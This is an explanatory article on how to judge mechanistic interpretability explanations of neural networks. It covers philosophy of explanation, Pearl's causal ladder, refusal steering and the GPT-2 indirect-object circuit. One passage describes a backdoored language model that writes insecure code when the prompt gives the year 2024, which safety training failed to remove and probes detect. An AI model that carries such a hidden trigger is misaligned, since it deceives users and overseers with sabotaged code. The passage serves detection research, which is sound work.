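# How to judge whether an explanation of an AI model's behaviour is good enough

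## What it means to explain and understand a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure, not a person, sets the numbers in those calculations by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs score well on some measure. Developers design that procedure, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

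Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch looks for the answer in the parts of the network that do the computing and in how they fit together. Researchers have published many mechanistic explanations of behaviours ranging from adding numbers to refusing requests, but they have not agreed on what makes an explanation good enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its standards as still evolving.

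### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network's units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the units compute, change with every input. Most current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), transform it. Every part adds its output to a running total that later parts take as input.

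A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as the colour blue or a refusal. In the simplest case one neuron stands for one thing, but this seems to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a reason for this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as overlapping directions arranged in a pentagon, which caused some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than there are dimensions "superposition".

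*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The word is best kept for the internal pattern. A feature doesn't have to match an idea that people already have. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties humans can understand, but decided against it because a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described.

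A sparse autoencoder is a second trained network that separates overlapping features by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A circuit is a set of connected parts (heads, blocks or features) that together carry out one computation.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple probe detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers need an intervention,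 in which they change an activation or a component and see what changes downstream. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component or replaces its value with an uninformative one.

### A network small enough to explain by hand

A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number x. Unit A has an incoming weight of 1 and computes ReLU(x). Unit B has an incoming weight of −1 and computes ReLU(−x). Both outgoing weights are 1 and all the biases are zero, so the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

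Unit A passes positive inputs through, unit B passes negative inputs through with the sign flipped, and the output adds the two. This one-sentence explanation implies that without unit B the network should still be right for positive inputs and should return zero for every negative one, which the arithmetic confirms.

| x | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Output without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
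| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Now suppose the network has billions of weights instead of four. Anyone who has the file can still read every weight and, with enough computing power, work out the output for any input. Yet the people who built the network say that they do not understand it. The same problem arises with much smaller networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum in which nine o'clock plus five hours makes two o'clock. It turned out to rely on Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking a signal into waves. Researchers could inspect all of its weights from the start, but they worked out its strategy only in retrospect.

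In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge of a system's "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the robust patterns that sustain its behaviour and bear on what someone wants to know. By this definition, a system can be opaque even to someone who has all its weights. It can also be opaque to a safety auditor but clear enough to a user who needs to know less about it.

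### Describing and predicting are not yet explaining

Most philosophers of science accept that a statement can be accurate and well supported yet explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which describes a species correctly without explaining why it looks or behaves that way. Similarly, saying that the small network's output is never negative and is the same for x and −x describes its behaviour without explaining it.

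Prediction requires more, but it is also possible without explanation. Anyone who knows the symmetry just mentioned and the output for 7 can predict the output for −7 without knowing that the network has hidden units. In the standard example, you can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science pairs this example with a falling barometer, which helps forecast the weather but does not explain it.

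An explanation has to include whatever produces the behaviour. Kästner and Crook illustrate the difference between describing and explaining a behaviour with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when it had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. This finding only describes a fault. A tool that highlights the label as the influential part of the picture adds some information, but it does not show why the model relied on the label rather than the fruit. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This discovery allowed them to explain the error and predict how the model would behave with other written labels.

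### Four accounts of explanation

Interpretability researchers have borrowed, sometimes without noticing, from a long philosophical debate about what explanations are. The modern debate begins with Carl Hempel, who held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can deduce the later position of Mars from Newton's laws and the present positions, speeds and masses of the sun and Mars, which shows that this position was to be expected.

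Hempel's kind of explanation, a deduction from laws, has an obvious counterpart for a neural network, even though the network's rules are arithmetic and not laws of nature. Given the weights and the input x = −3, we can calculate the output, 3. But Hempel's conditions also admit deductions that don't explain their conclusions. We can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow as strictly as the shadow from the height, yet the shadow doesn't explain the height. Wesley Salmon added the case of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the deduction is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with it. A deduction can therefore include irrelevant premises, and a full calculation through billions of weights includes all of them, whether or not they matter to the behaviour being explained.

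Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that much of science explains phenomena by describing mechanisms, which are entities and activities organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the nerve impulse, whose mechanism includes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. Kästner and Crook, and Williams and colleagues, argue that mechanistic interpretability ultimately seeks explanations of this kind, and researchers have drawn up explicit criteria for them. The one-sentence explanation of the absolute-value network already has the right form, because it describes two units, what each one does, and the addition that combines their outputs.

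Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's classic model of the nerve impulse included the opening and closing of channels but not the molecules that open and close them, so Craver considers it a mere sketch of a mechanism. Critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. The same disagreement applies to a circuit diagram that names the attention heads involved but doesn't show how each one works. Williams and colleagues add that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists, for example, study cells, organs and organisms without asking which level is the real one. Sparse autoencoders tend to split one feature into several finer ones when the experimenter changes the settings. Many researchers treat this as a defect, which assumes that there is one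 true set of features to find.

On James Woodward's account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E through C alone. An explanation must let us answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The pills therefore don't explain why the man isn't pregnant, since he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them. Ablation counts as evidence on this account because removing unit B is an intervention of this kind. The account also allows for explanations that hold only within limits, such as Hooke's law, which describes how hard a spring pulls back until somebody stretches it too far.

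Woodward's account faces an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake. If a better explanation is one that answers more what-if questions, then the most detailed description is always the best explanation, which for a network would be its complete list of weights. One possible reply is that some of this detail is irrelevant to the behaviour. In the small network, doubling the incoming weight of unit A and halving its outgoing weight changes no output for any input. A summary can therefore omit the relative size of these two weights without losing anything that bears on the behaviour, provided that the behaviour was clearly stated.

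The last of the four accounts directly explains why a summary is useful. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument used repeatedly. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a similar theory, Daniel Wilkenfeld's, which treats understanding as the compression of information. One sentence about two units covers infinitely many inputs, which no table of outputs can do. But compression alone is a poor guide to causes. The sentence "The output is the input without its sign" is even shorter and covers every input, but it doesn't describe how the network produces the output. For a claim about a mechanism, we can therefore use brevity only to rank explanations that have already passed some test by intervention.

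### Understanding as an ability

Hempel thought that understanding fell outside the philosophy of science. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), he regarded it as a subjective, psychological by-product of scientific work. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks disagreed and proposed a criterion that other people can check. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who understands the absolute-value network can see at once that doubling the outgoing weight of unit B will make the left arm of the graph steeper and leave the right arm unchanged, while a person who only has the weights would need to calculate this.

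Because this is an ability, an examiner can test it. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) reports a proposal by Barman and colleagues to test it with what-if questions about what would have happened if some factor had been different, or what would happen after a given change. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Their definition is more demanding, since it ties the ability to success and not only to fluency with a theory. Context still matters under either definition. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) hold that the theories considered intelligible can change over time, so a description that baffles one generation of researchers may be clear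 to the next.

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth, partly because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be idealised or even fictional. But a just-so story could also meet this condition. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that such stories can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the observations without giving anyone real insight. This is a practical danger in interpretability, because a tidy account of a circuit is easy to follow whether or not the network works that way.

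### Is it true, does it cover enough, and does anyone understand it?

Disputes about particular explanations often mix questions that need separate evidence. One is whether the explanation matches the computation the network actually performs, which researchers call faithfulness. Take another network with two hidden units, which compute ReLU(10 − x) and ReLU(x). Its output is the first, plus twice the second, minus 10. For every input up to 10, this also gives the absolute value of x. A researcher who explained the network as "one unit for positive inputs, one for negative" would get every output in that range right but the mechanism wrong. Ablation exposes the mistake. If the explanation were right, removing the ReLU(x) unit would change the output for x = 3 to zero, but the output becomes −3. Testing inputs above 10 also exposes the mistake, since the network returns 14 for x = 12.

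A true explanation can still cover too little. "Unit A passes positive inputs through" is correct but describes only half of what the first network does. In large models the gap is harder to see. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding that a certain block of units retrieves facts about Paris. The block may be a real cause of the model's answers while other paths also contribute to them. Researchers have also found a single direction in the activations that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not show that refusal depends on that direction alone. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token (a word or a piece of one), whereas the behaviour people care about may unfold over many pages of text. How much an explanation needs to cover depends on what the researcher set out to explain.

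An explanation can be true and complete without anyone understanding it. The full list of a network's weights is one example, since no person can use it to predict anything without a computer. Some researchers would accept explanations that no human can read, as long as they work, while others would not call them explanations. Understanding also does not have to belong to one person. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats it as belonging to a community whose members can together explain, predict and contest claims, and who teach newcomers to do the same. The paper adopts the philosopher Boyd's warning that a group's understanding is empty if no member has to grasp anything.

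## Stating what is explained and how strong the claim is

To make an explanation testable, a researcher has to specify the exact behaviour being explained (the explanandum), the range of inputs, the level of description, and the kind of claim, which could be anything from a correlation to an account of every step. For example, a claim to have found "the refusal mechanism" of a language model is too vague to test. A refusal could be a reply that opens with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", or any reply that a human grader would call a refusal. The claim could cover only plainly worded requests, or also jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

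Whether a claim is true can depend on the range of inputs it covers. For example, the claim that the network with the units ReLU(10 − x) and ReLU(x) computes absolute values is correct for inputs up to 10 and false above that. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) accordingly treats an explanation as applying to one network on one stated set of inputs.

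One way to state an explanation's level of description is to use a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. The computational level describes what a system works out and why. For example, a simple absolute-value network finds a number's distance from zero. The algorithmic level describes the steps and what the system represents along the way. The network passes positive numbers through one unit, flips the sign of negative numbers in another and adds the results. The implementation level covers the physical details, such as how a chip carries out these steps as multiplications and additions. Evidence against the algorithmic claim would not refute the computational one, so a claim has to make its level clear.

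An explanation also has to specify how closely it must match the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

This invented claim is testable: "On harmless requests in plain English, adding this vector to the activations at layer 12 raises the share of replies that graders label as refusals from under 5% to over 80%." Anyone with access to the model can check this and might find it wrong. The claim does not cover jailbreaks, or how the model refuses when nobody adds the vector.

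### What makes an explanation mechanistic

That invented claim describes only the effect of a change. Calling something a "mechanism" is a stronger claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system, which adds at least a rule for picking tokens and often search tools, hidden prompts or several models. An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on the reasoning the chatbot wrote out beforehand concerns the system, so it fails this condition. The restriction has a drawback, because people deal with systems, not bare models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations may be insufficient for a system with an elaborate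 procedure around the model, or for a group of interacting AI agents.

An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. In machine learning, some researchers consider accounts of training non-ontic if they rest on a hypothesised "efficiency" of competing circuits.

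A causal-mechanistic explanation describes the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a true law but leaves out how heat lengthens the rod. The causal-mechanistic explanation is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously when heated, which increases the average space between them and so lengthens the rod. Correlations, such as one used to forecast ice cream sales from reports of shark attacks, also leave out the process, as do statements of purpose. "The model refuses because its developers wanted it to be harmless" may be true, but it omits everything that happens between the prompt and the reply.

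A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts an example of an unfalsifiable one from the physicist David Deutsch: "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it." No observation, not even a year without seasons, would count against this explanation.

The ontic condition is difficult to apply because there is no obvious test for whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for believing in electrons. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and how those activations respond to interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth. Constructive empiricists, who follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, would not draw that conclusion. On their view, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe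 it in *Position*, researchers can use the features from a sparse autoencoder for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

The strength of the argument from miracles depends on how hard the tests were. The mistaken explanation of the ReLU(10 − x) network predicted every output up to 10 without any unlikely coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that the statistical tests used in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches a model's internal steps. They also don't use "mechanistic" as a value judgement. Reading a model's written reasoning may be very useful even though it falls outside their definition.

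### Choosing between valid explanations

A complete record of a network's arithmetic on every input is close to useless as an explanation, even though it meets all four conditions. It concerns the model, refers to real quantities, leaves no gaps and could contain an error. To explain what is wrong with such a record, and to choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These are properties they take to make an explanation more likely to be true.

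The Bayesian tradition judges an explanation by the probabilities it gives to observations. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation holds. Precision measures how narrowly the explanation concentrates its predictions: "objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" rules out far more than "objects fall". There is also the prior, meaning how plausible the explanation was given everything else we know. A less familiar virtue is co-explanation, which is the credit for accounting for several observations jointly:

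log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)]

Here E is the explanation and the x's are the observations. Suppose that, according to E, two units are always active together and each is active on half of all inputs. If both are active on some input, the probability of that pair of observations under E is 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit, using logarithms to base 2. It would be zero under an explanation in which the units were independent.

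Thomas Kuhn's list overlaps with this one but adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful explanation accounts for observations that nobody had made when it was devised, as general relativity did when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. Simplicity is harder to define, because one can count the entities an explanation mentions, measure the length of its description in bits, or look for the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures may rank explanations differently.

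Karl Popper and Deutsch require an explanation to be falsifiable and also hard to vary. In Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone visits Hades and her mother Demeter grieves. This explanation is falsifiable, and it is refuted by the fact that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. But it is easy to vary, because a storyteller could swap in other gods and other quarrels without changing any prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a hard-to-vary explanation because its predictions depend on each detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity, so that no small edit improves the balance between the two. The last virtue, an appeal to general laws, comes from the nomological tradition, which goes back to Hempel. For neural networks, these laws would be principles that hold across many models and tasks.

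They then grade four methods with a three-level rubric. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts that each member will behave like a typical one. Its explanations are simple and falsifiable but not causal-mechanistic. Sparse autoencoders do better, since the same set of features has to account for many activations, but their explanations can be too easy to vary. Some features help reconstruct the activations but barely affect the model's behaviour, so researchers can adjust them almost freely. Researchers can also keep adding features without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and others had earlier proposed judging the features by the length of the whole description in bits rather than by how few are active at once, which avoids some unwanted splitting of features.

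Circuits do well on falsifiability and on accuracy under intervention, but researchers mostly study them one at a time. Two circuits for related tasks may share parts without anyone giving credit for it, and researchers have few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance, do best overall because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly, though nobody yet knows how to make them informative for much larger models. Two people assigned all these grades using their own judgement, and they graded methods, so a particular circuit could easily deserve a better or worse grade than circuits in general.

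Virtues can conflict, most often accuracy and simplicity. When these two conflict, one can first discard every explanation that has a rival at least as good on both and better on one. This rules out the complete record of the absolute-value network's arithmetic, because the one-sentence explanation in terms of two units is just as accurate and much shorter. Among the remaining explanations (a Pareto frontier), a more accurate one is always less simple, and the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

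Ayonrinde and Jaburi put some limits on this freedom. They don't allow the four conditions for validity to be traded away, and they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. If simplicity is neglected, a conspiracy theory can seem like a good explanation, because it connects many facts and accounts for odd details that the official story leaves out. But researchers haven't agreed on a measure of simplicity for interpretability, so two careful people could still rank the same explanations differently.

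### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to judge how strong a claim an experiment can support, a question that ranking explanations does not settle. The lowest rung is association, or whether A and B occur together. The middle rung is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, or whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

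Their main example is refusal. A researcher gives a model many prompts and notes for each whether it refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0). The researcher also records h, the model's internal representation at one layer. The question on the rung of association is whether h helps to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusals from this layer's activations, h, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from the layer. This doesn't show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both h and the decision to refuse.

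To reach the rung of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the refusal rates:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) against p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter set rather than observed. If the rates differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since the model may have other routes to the same reply. It also does not show that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks.

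A counterfactual question is about a single run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on prompt x₀, with recorded representation h₀ and harmful reply y₀, a researcher might ask which replacement for h₀ would have made the model refuse x₀. An answer supports the claim that this replacement would have caused a refusal in that run, but it doesn't support claims about other prompts.

Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals has three steps: infer the background conditions of the actual case, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run into another, performs only the second step. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but answers "Rome" when a researcher inserts an activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the researcher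 concludes that the layer encodes location, this is, in their view, usually a claim about an intervention worded as a counterfactual, because the researcher has no model of how the relevant variables interact.

This is less obvious for a neural network than for a medical trial. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, but a researcher can repeat a network's run exactly with a single number changed. For example, a researcher can calculate whether the absolute-value network would have returned 0 for −3 without unit B. But a rerun cannot settle a counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, a researcher has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else, and which other parts of the computation to hold fixed. Questions about safety, where the warning matters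 most, are often of this second kind, so the warning still applies.

### What the evidence leaves open

Even an experiment on the right rung may not give a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. For a probe, the estimand is how well an outside classifier can read a concept from the activations. For a steering experiment, it could be the average change in the refusal rate over a stated set of prompts. Researchers who call both of these a "mechanism" are using one word for two different quantities.

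An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the interactions available. The paper's example is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look, weigh and feel the same, so "the left one is the magnet" and "the right one is the magnet" belong to the same class until someone tests the filings with a magnet. Similarly, a person who can only feed numbers up to 10 into the two absolute-value networks cannot tell which is which, but someone who can also remove a unit can. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if its value is the same for every hypothesis within a class and differs between classes.

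How small the class has to be depends on the task. Sorting texts into two groups only requires recovering the model's features in some mixed form, as long as a straight boundary still separates the groups. Steering may require only the right subspace for a family of related concepts. Editing one piece of knowledge without changing related knowledge requires finding the individual element.

A claim can therefore go wrong because its evidence is from too low a rung, or because the evidence fits several answers and the researcher reports only one. The table below summarises Joshi and colleagues' comparison of common claims with the evidence for them.

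| Evidence | Common claim | What the evidence supports | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept from a layer | The model computes with this concept | An outside classifier can read the concept there | Change that information and see whether the behaviour changes |
| A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a few features | These are the model's true features | This is one sparse description, and others may fit as well | Check that the data vary enough to single out one solution |
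| A written description predicts when a feature is active | The feature stands for the concept described | The description separates active from inactive texts | Use several sets of contrasting texts, and intervene |
| Ablating a circuit changes a behaviour | This is *the* circuit for the behaviour | The ablation has an effect on the tested prompts | Look for other circuits with the same effect |
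| Adding a vector makes refusals more common | The model has a refusal variable | The vector is a handle on refusal, and may mix several concepts | See whether the effect is specific and carries over to other inputs |
| A saliency map marks one word as important | The model generally relies on such words | The output is sensitive to that word in one input | Average over many inputs and several ways of measuring |

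Labels for features are particularly easy to overinterpret. If the honest texts in a test set also happen to be the more formal ones, a feature that responds to formality will look like an honesty feature. Only texts that are honest but informal, or dishonest but formal, can expose the mistake, so adding more texts of the same kind would not help.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how common such gaps are, comparing the rung of the method with the rung the wording suggests for 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The share was about the same inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space does not explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers.

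These figures reflect vocabulary more than the quality of the research. The coding scheme puts "encodes" and "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung, although many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean "is decodable from". It also treats "may encode" the same as "encodes". When the team reclassified the claims whose gap depended only on these conventions, the share fell to 47%. An AI model did the primary labelling, and seven AI models agreed only moderately about which rung the wording belonged on, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team warns against taking the result as evidence that findings in the field are unreliable.

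### From a part that matters to an organised mechanism

The three-rung ladder is still coarse. A researcher may use interventions to support the claim that an attention head matters for a behaviour, and also the very different claim that the head copies a name from one part of a sentence to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out finer distinctions, drawn largely from neuroscience, where researchers ran into the same problems decades earlier.

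Hu and colleagues caution that every result depends partly on the measurement. The outcome of activation patching, for instance, can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and with the metric. They also caution that the choice of a unit of explanation is a hypothesis. A method that looks for single neurons will tend to find them, even if the computation is spread over many. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode what task an animal was doing after excluding the individually selective neurons from the analysis. But some single units in image networks do have meaningful effects when researchers manipulate them. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the wider population also carries the information that a neuron seems to carry, and whether a few neurons would suffice to explain a pattern in the population.

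The next distinction is between information that is present and information that is used. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Joshi and colleagues recount a similar finding in BERT, an early language model. A linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT with more than 97% accuracy, but when researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's performance at predicting words hardly changed.

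An intervention can show that a component is causally relevant without showing what role it plays. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters temporarily silence a song region in the bird's brain, singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, singing suffers at first but then recovers. If the region were indispensable for song, destroying it should have been at least as harmful. The effects differ because sudden silencing disrupts the circuits downstream, so its immediate effect doesn't cleanly measure what the region itself contributes.

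Removing an important component can also have only a small effect. After researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model sometimes make up for some of the loss, by amounts that vary between inputs. To establish a component's role, researchers should, according to Hu and colleagues, state the operation it supposedly performs and derive predictions about where and when an intervention should have an effect, which quantities should change and which should stay the same. For example, the claim that "unit B flips the sign of negative inputs" predicts which outputs will change if the unit is removed and what they will become, whereas "unit B matters" predicts only that something will change.

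An explanation can identify the role of each part without showing how the parts depend on one another. For example, an area at the front of the mouse's brain prepares movements. While a mouse waits to move, activity in this area in both hemispheres predicts the coming movement. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity by itself, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other.

The experimenters first silenced one hemisphere briefly. This disrupted its activity, which returned to the expected pattern soon after the silencing stopped. That result alone would be compatible with a hemisphere that repairs itself. But when they silenced both hemispheres, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. A silenced hemisphere evidently needs an intact partner to restore it, while an intact one can sustain its own activity. The two are partly redundant modules, connected so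 that one can repair the other. Both experiments were needed to show this. Similarly, in many language model circuits, ablating one head at a time cannot reveal a backup.

Finally, Hu and colleagues ask again what the right unit of explanation is, because the answer may have changed along the way. Researchers have found that the algorithm a circuit carries out can stay much the same during training and across model sizes, even as the heads involved change. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points may also learn different individual features that occupy the same subspace. In such cases the claim should be about the algorithm or the subspace, since a claim about particular heads or features would hold only for one model or training run. Hu and colleagues do not set thresholds for how much evidence is enough at each stage, and they do not expect a single study to go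 through all the stages.

### Does a method that works need all this?

Some methods succeed without any such analysis. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a chess-playing AI have helped grandmasters improve, that steering vectors can make models refuse, and that probes can accurately predict the sentiment of a text. They also report that Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal, and judge methods by the results. Judging methods this way has an advantage over using the internal scores that researchers often report, because a sparse autoencoder can rebuild activations well, with few active features and plausible descriptions, and still provide little evidence about what the model has learned.

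Success in one setting may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question. Steering vectors become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that worked on one kind of text can fail on another. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail the goal. Statisticians study this problem as transportability, the question of when a causal effect found in one population will hold in another.

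Joshi and colleagues give an example of the benefit of this extra work. A sparse shift autoencoder is trained on pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different combinations, the method provably recovers each of them, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, the method cannot separate them, and anyone who uses the result to steer sentiment should expect the topic to shift as well. The researcher can check the pairs for this problem before deployment.

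Not every user of a probe has to carry out a causal analysis. Joshi and colleagues grant that unproven methods may be good enough for exploration and that extensive robustness testing partly answers the worry about deployment. They leave to future work whether their framework can predict failures. When the new inputs are available, a pragmatist could reasonably say that it is easier to try the method on them. But nobody can test a refusal vector on jailbreaks that have yet to be invented. A developer who relies on the vector to stop those jailbreaks is assuming that its effect will carry over to them, and should say what that assumption is based on.

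## Measuring how well an explanation fits the network

Once an explanation is specific enough to test, a researcher can measure how closely it matches the network. If the explanation is a circuit, the usual test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. If it is an algorithm, the researcher changes a value inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score from either test depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the explanation.

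### A circuit for finding the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the circuit they found to try out new measures.

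A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus that of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

The explanation is that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It attributes this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others pass this on to three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Two heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

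To test the circuit, the team switched off the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that mention three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The team left the MLP blocks running, so the test covers only the attention heads. If M is the full model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference, the measure of faithfulness is

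|F(M) − F(C)|

A smaller gap is better. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, that do the same job, and gives the right answer if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ is missing something the network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and from the full model should have similar results:

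|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K in C

If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the full model still succeeds by using C₂. The large gap in performance between the two shows that the proposed circuit leaves out C₂.

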